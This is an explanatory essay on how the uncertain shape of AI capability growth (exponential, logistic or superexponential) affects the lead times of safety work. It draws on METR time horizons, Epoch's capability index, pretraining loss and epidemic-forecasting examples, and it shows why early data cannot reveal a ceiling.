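# Planning AI safety work when the shape of AI progress is unknown

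## What is a capability curve, and why does its shape matter for safety planning?

A capability curve plots what the best artificial intelligence (AI) systems can do against time. Researchers, companies and governments use these curves to forecast when AI will be able to do a particular kind of work, such as a software project that takes an engineer a month. People who work on AI safety, the effort to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, also need them to estimate how long they have to finish a safeguard before the systems that require it exist. That time depends on where the curve stands today, how steep it is, and its shape, meaning whether it will stay that steep, flatten or get steeper.

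### Shapes of growth

In exponential growth a quantity y grows at a constant proportional rate r:

dy/dt = ry

In exponential growth, the speed of growth, dy/dt, is always the same fraction r of y, so each doubling takes the same time, about 0.69/r. Exponential growth is a straight line on a chart with a logarithmic vertical axis, where equal distances stand for equal multiples.

Logistic growth adds a brake:

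dy/dt = ry(1 − y/K)

Here K is the ceiling, which ecologists call the carrying capacity when they apply the equation to animal populations. While y is small compared with K, the bracket is close to 1 and growth is nearly exponential. At a tenth of the ceiling, the proportional growth rate is still 90% of r. At half the ceiling, it has fallen to half of r and the curve stops steepening, which makes this the inflection point. Afterwards y slowly approaches K without reaching it, so the whole curve looks like a stretched S.

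Growth is superexponential when the proportional rate itself rises, so that each doubling takes less time than the last. Many equations behave this way. A common one is

dy/dt = ay^(1+p), with p greater than zero,

which mathematicians call hyperbolic. The proportional rate is ay^p, and it goes up with y. Each doubling takes 2^(−p) times as long as the one before it, so the doubling times shrink like the terms of a geometric series, and their sum is finite. Taken literally, y becomes infinite on a definite date. Nothing real does that, so a hyperbolic curve can describe at most a stretch of growth.

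There are arguments for each shape in the case of AI, and *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) sets out several of them. It starts from "effective compute", the computing power available to AI developers multiplied by gains in the efficiency of algorithms. Each year, better hardware multiplies effective compute by about 1.5, rising investment by 2.5 and better algorithms by 3, which together make roughly tenfold growth. If capability is proportional to effective compute, it grows exponentially too. If each equal step in capability requires multiplying compute by the same factor, capability grows only linearly. If AI systems speed up the research that produces their successors, the growth rate would rise with the level already reached, making growth hyperbolic. *From AGI to ASI* adds that in finite systems, frictions typically slow growth well before the date when a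 hyperbolic curve would reach infinity, which bends the curve into an S.

These possibilities are harder to keep apart than the equations suggest, because a series of logistic curves can add up to an exponential one. Suppose that each method of building AI has its own ceiling, and that every two years a new method comes along with a ceiling ten times higher. With t in years, method number i contributes

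10^i × K/(1 + e^(−r(t − 2i))).

The total is the sum of the contributions of all methods, past and future. After two years, each method contributes exactly ten times what the method before it contributed at the start of that period, so the total is also ten times larger. (The sum is finite only if each method rises faster than the total does, which here requires r above about 1.15 a year.) The total therefore grows tenfold every two years indefinitely, even though each method's contribution levels off. On a logarithmic axis, it is a straight line with a slight ripple. The line flattens if new methods stop arriving and bends upwards if they arrive at shorter and shorter intervals. A long record of steady exponential growth therefore doesn't prove that growth has no limit, since it may only show that new methods have so far arrived at regular intervals.

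### Three measures and their scales

All of this leaves open what y is. There is no natural unit of AI capability, and forecasters rely on a few constructed measures.

The time horizon expresses capability in human working time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), a paper from the non-profit evaluator METR, proposed it because the practical meaning of ordinary test scores is unclear. The procedure, as METR described it in March 2026, begins with about 230 tasks that range from one second of human work to more than 20 hours. People do the tasks against the clock, and where no successful timing exists a researcher estimates the length. Each AI model then attempts each task, typically eight times, and either passes or fails. To the results METR fits the function

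p = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

Here p is the model's probability of success on a task that takes people time t, and the fit gives h and β for each model. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope β determines how quickly p falls as tasks get longer, so the horizons at other success rates depend on β as well as h. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β). If h were 16 hours, the 80% horizon would be four hours with a β of 1 and one hour with a β of 0.5.

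METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* specifies that a 16-hour horizon refers to the time a human expert needs for a task, not the time the AI spends working. The logistic function σ describes how one model performs on tasks of different lengths, so its shape doesn't show whether capability will level off over the years.

METR says its estimate of a single model's time horizon is often uncertain by a factor of two in both directions, mainly because there are so few tasks. The human timings are also rough, with about 80% falling within a factor of three of a task's true length. Better results can even lower the estimate. When METR altered the data so that Claude Opus 4.6, which then had the longest horizon, passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9 because the fitted curve could drop more steeply. The tasks also come from software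 and research, and METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) cautions that AI ability varies greatly from one type of task to another. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

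The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, merges many benchmarks, as researchers call standard tests for AI, into one score. A single benchmark makes a poor capability curve. Its score cannot pass 100%, so it traces an S whether or not AI itself is slowing. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, gets round this by placing models and benchmarks on one common scale, with a method close to the one that lets examiners compare students who sat different exams. Epoch AI models the expected score of model m on benchmark b as

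σ(α(C − D)),

where C is the model's capability, D the benchmark's difficulty and α the benchmark's slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. From the table of known scores the method estimates every C, D and α at once. The slopes matter a good deal. Two benchmarks in the index, WeirdML and ARC-AGI, have the same difficulty, but a model needs about 35 points of extra capability to go from 20% to 80% on the first and only about 13 on the second. Because old and new benchmarks overlap in the models that took them, the scale can run on after any one test has become too easy.

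Epoch AI then sets the scale by convention, assigning 130 to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to OpenAI's GPT-5. Epoch AI notes that the scale has no maximum and that a score has meaning only in comparison with other scores.

Pretraining loss measures something narrower. Developers first train a language model to predict a huge body of text, and only later train it by reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and success is rewarded. Loss is how badly the model predicts unseen text after the first stage:

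loss = −(1/N) × Σ log(probability the model gave to each actual token),

where a token is a word or piece of a word and N is the number of tokens. Lower is better. Perplexity, the term that OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), prefers in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, is the same quantity before one takes the logarithm. OpenAI's figures, as overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists them, run from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 through 0.91 for GPT-4 to 0.76 for a later model. If these are natural logarithms per token, the typical probability that the model gave to the correct token rose from 37% to 47%.

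Such figures are hard to compare between companies. OpenAI's come from a fixed set of its own code that it kept out of training, as Cotra and Denain (2026) describe in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, and another company's code may be easier or harder to predict. Loss also does not depend on the reinforcement learning stage, as Kaplan (2026), chief science officer of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Models learn to solve science problems and write code in that stage, so loss does not measure those gains. For example, three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet had nearly equal loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the company's version of the ECI, according to the Japanese site oaoage in *Anthropic の研究* (2026).

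So the claim that "AI is growing exponentially" is incomplete without a measure. When Epoch AI launched the ECI, it observed that a 5-point gain corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon. If that relation holds and the index rises linearly by 15 points a year, about the pace Epoch AI fitted to the period from April 2024 to the end of 2025, then the time horizon doubles three times a year. It would then be correct to describe the same models' progress as linear on the ECI and exponential in time horizon.

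Strictly, "exponential" is not defined for the ECI, because a constant proportional rate requires a true zero, which hours have and ECI points lack. One can still ask whether the index is speeding up, but the answer depends on the assumption that every benchmark follows the same S-shaped function of capability. Loss has a floor above zero, since some text is unpredictable for any reader. A loss curve can flatten even if capabilities do not. The choice of measure also affects whether progress appears to be accelerating. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* examined four measures and found strong evidence of a speed-up in three of them, but not in the fourth.

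### A worked example

This example uses the time horizon as the measure of capability, with invented numbers. The best AI system has a 50% horizon of 16 hours, and the next doubling will take four months. A planner cares about two thresholds, 167 hours (about a month of human work) and 2,000 hours (about a year).

If growth is exponential, the horizon reaches a month of work after about 13.5 months and a year of work after about 28. If instead each doubling takes 15% less time than the last, which is hyperbolic growth with p at about 0.23, it reaches them after about 11 and 18 months. Under a logistic curve with the same r and a ceiling of 100 hours, it never reaches either.

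| Months from now | Exponential (hours) | Superexponential (hours) | Logistic, ceiling 100 (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| 4 | 32 | 32 | 28 |
| 8 | 64 | 73 | 43 |
| 12 | 128 | 205 | 60 |
| 18 | 362 | 1,930 | 81 |
| 24 | 1,024 | 295,000 | 92 |

The last superexponential figure is well over a century of work because the equation is close to the date when it goes to infinity (just under 27 months), and by then it no longer describes anything real. The earlier figures are still useful. The two growing curves reach the near threshold little more than two months apart, which would affect few plans, but they reach the far threshold almost ten months apart.

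### Lead time, and the decisions that depend on it

The lead time of a piece of safety work is the time from starting it to being able to use it. For example, a method for monitoring AI systems might need a year of research and another year of testing and installation, and have to be ready when AI can do year-long projects. Work on it must begin within the next four months if progress follows the exponential curve, and should have begun six months ago if progress follows the superexponential curve.

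Safety work with a two-year lead time has to start before the data can show which curve is the true one. The exponential and superexponential curves do not differ by a factor of two, the typical error on a single model's horizon, until almost 14 months have passed. If the superexponential curve is the true one, the far threshold is then little more than four months away, and the monitoring method still needs 24 months. The logistic curve separates from the exponential one somewhat sooner, at a little over 11 months. A trend through many models is more reliable than a single measurement, so a careful analyst might tell the curves apart earlier, though the models attempt the same tasks and so share some of the error. Whether early data can determine the shape at all is a question of what statisticians call identifiability, but the answer does not change when the two-year work has to start.

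Planners must make three kinds of decision without knowing the curve's shape. One is how to set a research agenda. A funder or research team must divide its people between work that would be usable within months and work that would take years to become useful, and the shape determines how much of the longer-term work will be ready in time.

Timelines bets, in which forecasters stake money or reputation on the date when AI will reach some level, are another. Organisations make a similar bet when they hire or borrow based on such a date. A bet's threshold determines what it can reveal about the curve's shape. In the example, the horizon passes 167 hours within 15 months on both growing curves, so a bet on that outcome tests only for a low ceiling. A bet on 2,000 hours within 20 months would distinguish the two growing curves.

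Laboratory policies often rely on triggers, which are measured levels of capability at which a company must take a stated action. Pachocki's proposal works this way. Kaplan explains that developers would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and would not pass a limit until they could understand and monitor their systems well enough. Triggers are attractive because nobody needs to forecast their dates, but the shape of the curve still determines how long a company has between one trigger and the next. If a laboratory in the example must begin preparations when the horizon reaches 167 hours and finish them by 2,000 hours, it has about 14 months on the exponential curve and about 7 on the superexponential one. On the logistic curve, the horizon never reaches the first trigger, and anything the laboratory built in advance goes unused.

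## Why can early data not separate logistic from exponential growth?

A logistic curve and an exponential curve that start at the same level with the same growth rate separate very slowly. An exact formula gives the gap between them, which determines how accurate a measurement must be to reveal a ceiling.

### The size of the gap

Let both curves start at the level y0. After time t the exponential has reached

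E = y0 × e^(rt).

The logistic equation, dy/dt = ry(1 − y/K), is easier to solve for 1/y than for y. Dividing both sides by −y² turns it into

d(1/y)/dt = −r(1/y − 1/K),

so the distance between 1/y and 1/K shrinks at the constant rate r. Therefore 1/y − 1/K = (1/y0 − 1/K)e^(−rt), and rearranging gives

y = E/(1 + (y0/K)(e^(rt) − 1)).

The denominator contains the whole effect of the ceiling. It starts at 1 and stays close to 1 for as long as E is small compared with K. Since y0 × e^(rt) is simply E, one can eliminate t and write the ratio of the two curves as

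y/E = (1 − y/K)/(1 − y0/K).

If growth began far below the ceiling, y0/K is negligible and y is close to E(1 − y/K). The percentage by which the logistic curve falls short of the exponential then roughly equals the percentage of the ceiling it has reached.

| Logistic level (share of ceiling) | Exponential at the same moment (share of ceiling) | Shortfall | Doublings behind | Delay if a doubling takes four months |
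|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5.3% | 5% | 0.07 | 0.3 months |
| 10% | 11% | 10% | 0.15 | 0.6 months |
| 25% | 33% | 25% | 0.42 | 1.7 months |
| 50% (inflection point) | 100% | 50% | 1 | 4 months |
| 75% | 300% | 75% | 2 | 8 months |
| 90% | 900% | 90% | 3.3 | 13.3 months |

Even at its inflection point, the logistic curve is only one doubling behind the exponential. The gap is smaller still if the first recorded value is already a sizeable fraction of the ceiling. In the worked example of the previous section, where the horizon starts at 16 hours under a ceiling of 100, the logistic curve passes its inflection point after about 9.6 months. The logistic horizon is then 50 hours and the exponential horizon is 84, which is larger by a factor of 1.7.

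### Measurement error

One doubling is small next to the error in measurements of AI. METR first put the 50% time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, at 4 hours 49 minutes. The 95% confidence interval ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, a factor of 11, or about three and a half doublings. The interval comes from bootstrapping, or recalculating the estimate many times on randomly redrawn sets of tasks (METR, 2026). In the same note, on the limits of the measure, METR reports having no idea whether the true horizon was 3.5 hours or 6.5, which differ by nearly a doubling.

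If an exponential trend had predicted 20 hours for this model, the measurement of 4 hours 49 minutes could not have refuted it, because 20 hours is inside the interval. Yet a logistic curve falls that far below its early exponential trend only when it reaches about three quarters of its ceiling.

In January 2026, METR (2026) released Time Horizon 1.1, which improved the estimates by raising the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The new estimate for Opus 4.5 was 320 minutes, with an interval from 170 to 729 minutes. The interval spans a little over two doublings, and its upper end is 2.3 times the estimate. A logistic curve falls below the exponential by that factor at 56% of its ceiling. The inflection point comes earlier, at 50%, so a single measurement this uncertain still could not reveal a ceiling before the inflection point.

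METR notes that comparisons between models are a little more precise than the separate intervals suggest, because the models share some of the error. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor doesn't change the shape of the trend, but errors that vary with task length can distort it, because newer models' horizons depend on longer tasks. METR timed people on only five of the 31 long tasks and estimated the length of the rest.

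The switch to the new tasks shows roughly how large such errors can be. METR's published estimates imply that GPT-5's horizon was 16 times that of a late-2023 version of GPT-4 on the old set and 59 times on the new one, a difference of nearly two doublings for the same models. METR attributes most of the revisions to the tasks and to random variation between runs. A logistic curve falls two doublings below the exponential it first followed only when it reaches three quarters of its ceiling, so the choice of tasks can change the apparent shape of progress as much as a nearby ceiling would.

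### A fitted exponential absorbs part of the bend

The table compares the logistic curve with an exponential that has the correct initial growth rate. Forecasters have to estimate that rate from the same data. If those data come from a logistic curve, the best-fitting exponential has a lower growth rate and a higher starting point than the true ones.

In a made-up example, seven AI systems are released one doubling time apart and lie exactly on a logistic curve, climbing from 1.5% of the ceiling to 50%. An exponential fit, which is a straight line through the logarithms of their levels, accounts for 99.4% of the variance, but its growth rate is 15% below the true r. The last system is only 0.23 doublings, or about 15%, below this line, compared with a full doubling in the table. Three doubling times later, the fitted line reaches 3.4 times the ceiling, while the real curve reaches 89% of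 it.

The same thing happens with real tumours. In *A closer look at parameter identifiability*, Porthiyas, Nussey and colleagues (2023) fitted several growth equations to measurements from ten mice, each injected with about 1 cubic millimetre of cancer cells. The best logistic fit put the starting volume at about 10 cubic millimetres, and the best exponential fit put it at about 20. When the researchers allowed for tumours too small or too large to measure, the estimates fell to 4.5 for the logistic and 8.4 for the exponential, which was still almost twice as high. The exponential estimate is higher because an exponential curve cannot slow down, so it fits slowing growth by starting too high.

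### Identifiable in principle, but not in practice

Statisticians call a parameter such as the logistic curve's ceiling structurally identifiable if perfect, unlimited data from the model would determine its value. They call it practically identifiable if the finite, noisy data available determine it closely enough to be useful.

The ceiling of a logistic curve passes the structural test easily. Three exact readings at equal intervals are enough. Write a, b and c for one divided by the first, second and third reading. The distances of a, b and c from 1/K form a geometric sequence, and therefore

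K = (a + c − 2b)/(ac − b²).

For example, a curve with a ceiling of 100 that starts at 1 and initially doubles about once per interval gives the readings 1, 1.980 and 3.883. From these, the formula returns the correct ceiling of 100. If the third reading is 1% too low, it returns 49, and if the third reading is 1% too high, it returns a negative number, which would mean faster than exponential growth with no ceiling.

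*Structural and Practical Identifiability of Phenomenological Growth Models for Epidemic Forecasting* (2025) proves structural identifiability for generalised logistic growth, a more flexible curve whose early growth can also be slower than exponential. The proof needs only the number of new cases over time. But it assumes perfect data, and the three readings above show that identifiability under that assumption may be of little use.

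Early data cannot separate logistic from exponential growth because the ceiling, K, hardly affects the early part of the logistic curve. If growth began far below the ceiling, raising K by 1% raises the current level, y, by about y/K percent. When y is a twentieth of K, raising K by 10% raises y by only about half a percent. *Parameter estimation and uncertainty quantification using information geometry* (Sharp, Browning and colleagues, 2022) uses sensitivities of this kind to calculate the Fisher information, a measure of how much the data reveal about each parameter. It suggests that readings far below the ceiling may contain no information about it.

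#### The profile likelihood

A standard way to find the range of ceilings that fit a set of data is the profile likelihood. The likelihood of a set of parameter values is the probability, or probability density, of the observed data if those values were true. To build the profile for the ceiling K, an analyst fixes K at each of a range of values, adjusts r and y0 to fit the data as well as possible, and records how far the logarithm of the likelihood falls below its overall maximum. The ceilings for which it falls less than about 1.92 below the maximum form an approximate 95% confidence interval (Browning and Simpson, 2022, *Geometric analysis enables biological insight from complex non-identifiable models using simple surrogates*).

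*Parameter identifiability in PDE models of fluorescence recovery after photobleaching* (2023) explains how to read a parameter's likelihood profile. If the profile is completely flat, the parameter is structurally non-identifiable. If it drops quickly on both sides of its peak, the data determine the parameter. If it fails to drop on one or both sides, the parameter is practically non-identifiable.

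With early data, the profile log-likelihood of the ceiling K drops only on the low side. Very low ceilings fit badly because the curve would have to flatten below levels already measured. As K goes to infinity, the logistic curve becomes an exponential, so the profile levels off at the value for the best exponential fit. If that value is within 1.92 of the maximum, the confidence interval for K has no upper end. The data therefore rule out exponential growth exactly when they place an upper bound on the ceiling.

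Suppose the measured levels of the seven invented systems happen to be exactly right, but the analyst knows only that each is accurate to within a factor of two, the typical error on a METR horizon, and that the errors are independent. The best exponential is then only 0.25 below the maximum, and the interval for the ceiling starts at about 0.3 times its true value and has no upper limit. With two more systems, the curve reaches 80% of the ceiling, but the exponential is still only 1.7 below the maximum. Adding a tenth system, at 89% of the ceiling, increases the difference to 3.4, which rules out the exponential.

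One system per doubling time is close to the real supply, since METR's original series had 17 record-setting models over about twelve doublings. A longer record helps because it fixes the starting point and the growth rate, so the exponential can't be adjusted as much to fit the bend. If the invented record reached back indefinitely at the same density, the difference would be 2.9 at the inflection point, enough to reject the exponential there. But this requires a growth rate that was constant until the ceiling began to matter. If the rate has changed, old models are a poor guide to the present rate. In METR's update, the doubling time was 196 days for the whole period from 2019, 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for those since 2024.

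#### Attempts to estimate a ceiling early

Browning and Simpson simulated a tumour whose radius eventually reaches about 320 micrometres, then tried to estimate that final radius by fitting a logistic curve to noisy measurements. With 22 daily measurements over three weeks and a typical error of 20 micrometres, they got a finite range for the final radius. They then took all 22 measurements in the first five days and cut the error to 2 micrometres. These early data determined the growth rate about as well as before but, despite being ten times as accurate, gave only a lower bound on the final radius, roughly the size the tumour had already reached.

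Measurements from beyond the inflection point can still leave the growth rate and ceiling uncertain if they are taken at too few dates. Sharp and colleagues simulated a coral reef regrowing towards a ceiling of about 80% of the area, with the starting level treated as known and the inflection point at about 5.1 years. Thirty observations, divided between 2.74 and 6.84 years, left an extremely wide range of plausible combinations of growth rate and ceiling. With data at only two dates, faster growth under a lower ceiling fits the data about as well as slower growth under a higher one. The estimate was much better when the same total number of observations included some at 10.95 years, when the reef had almost stopped growing.

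In *Parameter uncertainty in dynamical models*, Karami, Smirnova and colleagues (2026) studied how uncertainty in a model's parameters changes as an epidemic unfolds. They simulated generalised logistic growth with a final size of 20,000 cases, added noise, and fitted the model to longer and longer stretches of the data, repeating each set-up 500 times. They measured uncertainty as the base-10 logarithm of the ratio of a confidence interval's upper end to its lower end, so a value of 1 means a tenfold range. The final size was the least certain of the three parameters. In the noisier simulations, its uncertainty could increase as growth began to slow. It dropped sharply once the data included the period after the peak in new cases, which is the inflection point of the cumulative curve.

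Karami and colleagues call a parameter "poorly constrained" if it scores 1 or above on their scale. The first interval for Claude Opus 4.5 scores 1.05 and the revised one 0.63. Both figures describe the error in a single point on the capability curve, before any attempt to infer a ceiling from the curve.

In the mouse tumours, too, the data gave a good lower bound on the ceiling but generally not an upper one. Porthiyas and colleagues used Bayesian statistics, which combine the data with a prior, a statement of how plausible each value was beforehand. A prior that is uniform in volume makes a ceiling between 10,000 and 20,000 cubic millimetres ten times as probable as one between 1,000 and 2,000. A prior that is uniform in the logarithm of volume makes them equally probable. Because the data did little to rule out high ceilings, the choice of prior largely determined how high the ceiling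 might be. A precise ceiling for AI estimated from data of this kind may likewise depend mostly on the forecaster's prior.

### Does it help to assume that the curve is logistic?

With accurate enough data, forecasters could calculate a logistic curve's ceiling long before growth reached it, provided they knew the curve was logistic. *Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) argues that they rarely know this, and that their estimate of the ceiling then comes from the assumption that the curve is logistic.

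They write S-shaped growth in a general form,

y' = k × H(y) × y,

where y' is the speed of growth, k the initial growth rate, L the ceiling and H a brake that falls from 1 at y = 0 to 0 at y = L. The logistic curve has the brake H = 1 − y/L, a straight line. If the brake is known to be a straight line, any two points on it determine where it reaches zero. Otherwise, data up to the present level show only the part of the brake that has already acted, and the ceiling depends on the rest.

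Sandberg and colleagues give an example in which early data contain no information about the ceiling at all:

y' = min(1, 2 − 2y/L) × y.

While y is below L/2, the second term in the bracket is greater than 1, so the minimum is 1 and the equation is y' = y, which is exactly exponential growth. Above L/2, the second term is less than 1 and the equation becomes y' = 2y(1 − y/L), which is logistic growth with an initial rate of 2. Growth is fastest at L/2, so the curve is exponential all the way to its inflection point. An ordinary logistic curve that began far below its ceiling is one doubling behind the exponential by then, but this curve is not behind at all. Even infinitely many error-free readings below L/2 would not be enough to determine L. If AI time horizons grew in this way and stood at 16 hours today, every ceiling from 32 hours to infinity would have produced the same history.

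Sandberg and colleagues describe functions with a sharp corner, like the one at L/2, as crude approximations to many real cases, but a late slowdown can have a physical cause. In the tumour model that Browning and Simpson used to generate their data, nutrients reach every cell while the tumour is small, and it grows at the full rate. Growth slows only when the radius passes 120 micrometres and the cells at the centre begin to run short of nutrients. The five days of early data ended when the radius was about 53 micrometres. Those measurements all came from the exponential phase, so making them more accurate could not have revealed the final size.

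Mixed populations can also make different growth curves look the same early on. Sandberg and colleagues simulated two epidemics, each in a population split into groups of 10% and 90%. The groups' immunity and incubation periods differed between the two simulations. The case counts were the same for 18 days and then diverged strongly, because the early cases held little information about the larger group. The spread of a new technology could be similar if the first users behave differently from everyone else.

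The way growth slows also matters when fitting measured data. Porthiyas and colleagues fitted a family of equations in which one extra parameter controls how suddenly growth slows. At one extreme, growth slows gradually from the start, and at the other it is exponential until it hits the ceiling. The best estimate of the ceiling was about 10,000 cubic millimetres at the first extreme and about 1,000 at the second, yet the quality of the fit barely changed. Two analysts who each considered only one equation from this family could therefore have reported ceilings that differed by up to a factor of ten.

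Collecting more data does not necessarily correct a wrong assumption about how growth slows. In *A cautionary tale of model misspecification and identifiability*, Browning, Flegg and Murphy (2025) simulated cells growing back into a gap in a cell layer, with a true initial growth rate of 1 per day. They fitted a logistic curve to the average density, ignoring the cells' uneven spread. With five measurements at each time, the 95% interval for the growth rate was 0.65 to 0.70. With 200, it was 0.689 to 0.697, almost six times narrower but still around a value that was 30% too low. A second experiment with a narrower gap gave 0.909 to 0.918, so the cells in the two experiments seemed to grow at different rates even though they were identical.

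When Browning and colleagues estimated the shape of the brake from the data, the intervals with 200 measurements were 0.91 to 1.05 and 0.95 to 1.11. Both were wider and contained the true value. These experiments test estimates of the initial growth rate, but early data reveal little about the ceiling for the same reason that late data reveal little about early growth. In another simulation, the data started at half the ceiling, and the initial growth rate was uncertain by several orders of magnitude when the shape of the brake was again estimated from the data. The logistic curve had given a precise answer only because it assumed a fixed link between early growth and growth near the ceiling.

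The logistic curve's fit was almost indistinguishable from that of the more flexible model, so it would have given an analyst little sign that the logistic model was wrong. The researchers note that examining the residuals (the differences between the data and the fitted curve) or testing predictions on new data can reveal a wrong model. However, the new data that would be most useful for forecasting a ceiling do not exist yet.

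Knowing the mechanism can narrow the range, but evidence on how much it helps is limited. Sandberg and colleagues took five noisy readings from a logistic curve before its inflection point and estimated its ceiling, whose true value was 1. Over 500 repetitions, the average estimate was 0.88 when the growth rate was unknown and 1.04 when it was known. These averages are weak support for their view that knowing the growth rate helps, because their prior spread the ceiling evenly between 0 and 2. The prior's average was already 1, so an analyst who ignored the readings would have had a more accurate average estimate than either.

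Before a logistic curve reaches its inflection point, estimates of its ceiling tend to drift towards twice the current level, which puts the inflection point close to the present. The estimate then rises with the curve, a pattern also seen in forecasts of real epidemics. Sandberg and colleagues therefore recommend reading an early estimate as a lower bound on the ceiling, unless growth is strongly limited from the start, in which case it is better read as an upper bound.

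A firmer estimate of the limit has to come from information other than the growth data. Epidemic forecasters know from the first day that the number of people infected cannot exceed the population. AI forecasters have no comparable upper bound, because neither the time horizon nor the ECI has a known maximum.

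## How have forecasts of turning points fared in epidemics, populations and technology?

Epidemiologists know that every outbreak ends and roughly why, but they have struggled to forecast when growth will turn. So have demographers and energy analysts. Some predicted that growth would stop sooner than it did, and others that it would continue without limit. One famous forecast was accurate for thirty years before it failed.

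### Spain in March 2020

By late March 2020, Spain had been in lockdown for two weeks, and active COVID-19 cases were visibly departing from their early exponential growth. Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020), in *Predictability*, asked whether such data could show if the lockdown would make the epidemic peak, and when.

Their model adds confinement to the standard description of an epidemic, in which susceptible people become infected and then recover or die. Infected people pass on the virus at rate β and recover or die at a combined rate λ. During a lockdown, susceptible people enter confinement at rate q and leave it at rate p, because they have essential jobs or break the rules. As long as only a small part of the population has caught the virus, the growth rate of active cases t days into the lockdown is

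g(t) = β × (p + q × e^(−(p+q)t))/(p + q) − λ.

The fraction is the share of susceptible people who are not confined. It starts at 1 and falls towards p/(p + q), so the growth rate falls from β − λ towards βp/(p + q) − λ. If this final rate is negative, cases peak and then decline. If it is positive, the epidemic shifts to slower exponential growth, which continues until few susceptible people are left. The curve bends downwards in both cases, so a bend does not show that growth will stop.

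An epidemic that will peak and one that will keep growing can look almost identical for weeks. With the daily rates that Castro and colleagues used in a simulation (β = 0.425, q = 0.062, p = 0.007 and λ = 0.021), cases at first double every 1.7 days. The lockdown eventually stretches the doubling time to about a month, but cases keep growing for as long as the formula applies. If p is 0.002 instead, cases peak after 62 days. Eighteen days into the lockdown, the growth rate has fallen from 0.40 a day to 0.13 in the epidemic that keeps growing and to 0.12 in the one that will peak. Their case numbers differ by less than 8% at that point, but by a factor of six by day 90.

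The researchers fitted the model to Spain's official counts from 1 to 29 March. This gave them 18 days of lockdown data, because they dated the start of confinement to 11 March, when schools and universities closed. The fitted curve matched the past counts closely, but the 95% range of forecasts ran from flattening to continued exponential growth. The fit gave a 26% probability that confinement would make cases peak and a 74% probability that it would only slow their growth.

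Cases peaked around 18 April. This does not make the forecast wrong, since events with a probability of 26% happen about a quarter of the time. The forecast also assumed that existing measures would continue, but on 30 March, the day after the last data point, the government closed all non-essential businesses for two weeks. Castro and colleagues think the closure may have contributed substantially to the peak. The outcome is therefore weak evidence of the forecast's quality.

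The epidemic remained hard to forecast even after its peak. With data up to 9 May, three weeks after the peak, the researchers' estimates of when the number of cases would fall below 1,000 still spread over about three months, centred on the end of October.

To test whether poor data were to blame, the researchers simulated an epidemic with the rates given above, with no noise and no missing days, and fitted the model to its growing phase. The forecasts still varied widely. The fit left a 3% chance that the lockdown had brought the epidemic under control, although in the simulation it had not. The fitting method estimated the size of the noise instead of setting it to zero, so this is a failure of practical identifiability, and the parameters may still be structurally identifiable. The result shows that even a small allowance for error can make the forecasts vary widely. Adding more days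 of data sometimes increased the uncertainty, in both the real and the simulated epidemic.

A logistic curve would have hidden the threshold between slowing an epidemic and stopping it, because every logistic curve has a ceiling. An analyst who fits one to data that show growth slowing will therefore always forecast an end to growth. Castro and colleagues warn governments not to treat slowing growth as a reason to delay control measures.

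### What an outbreak reveals first

Some features of an outbreak become clear much earlier than others. In *Accurately summarizing an outbreak using epidemiological models takes time*, Case, Young and Hébert-Dufresne (2023) simulated a standard outbreak with three unknowns: the infection rate β, the recovery rate α and the share of the population susceptible at the start, S0. For each quantity they wanted to estimate, they calculated how much more probable its true value became, on average, as daily counts came in.

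They describe three phases of learning. While infections grow exponentially, the data quickly reveal the growth rate, βS0 − α. After five days, the estimated probability of its true value had risen more than 25-fold. When infections begin to level off, the data reveal the height and date of the peak. During the decline, infections fall at close to the recovery rate, α, so the data gradually reveal α and rule out some remaining combinations of β and S0.

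The final size of the outbreak stays uncertain for much longer than the growth rate, because very different outbreaks can start at the same growth rate. Suppose α is 0.2 a day. An infection rate of 1.5 with half the population susceptible gives an initial growth rate of 0.55 a day, and so does an infection rate of 0.83 with 90% susceptible. If 1% of the population is infectious at the start, the first outbreak goes on to infect about 49% of the population and the second about 88%.

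The susceptible share was especially hard to learn. Case and colleagues repeated the calculation for many combinations of β and S0, using data up to the day after the peak. For a quarter of these combinations, the data on average made the true susceptible share slightly less probable than under the prior. Mild outbreaks were generally harder to learn about than severe ones, even though they supplied more days of data before the peak. Conditions were favourable in all these cases, since the data had little noise and the analyst used the correct model.

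#### Growth that is slower than exponential from the start

These models all begin with exponential growth, but real outbreaks may not. Epidemiologists often use the generalised growth model,

dC/dt = rC^a,

where C is the cumulative number of cases and a lies between 0 and 1. It has the same form as the equation for hyperbolic growth, but with an exponent below 1 instead of above it. When a is 1, growth is exponential, and when a is 0, the number of new cases per day is constant. In between, each doubling takes 2^(1−a) times as long as the one before. On a logarithmic axis the curve bends downwards from the beginning, yet it has no ceiling.

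*Structural and Practical Identifiability of Phenomenological Growth Models for Epidemic Forecasting* fitted a growth model with a ceiling to weekly mpox and Ebola counts and to COVID-19 counts. The best-fitting exponents were 0.84 for mpox, 0.85 for Ebola and 0.7 for COVID-19. With an exponent of 0.7, each doubling takes 23% longer than the last even before the ceiling has any effect. An analyst who assumed that early growth was exponential could mistake this slowdown for the approach of a ceiling.

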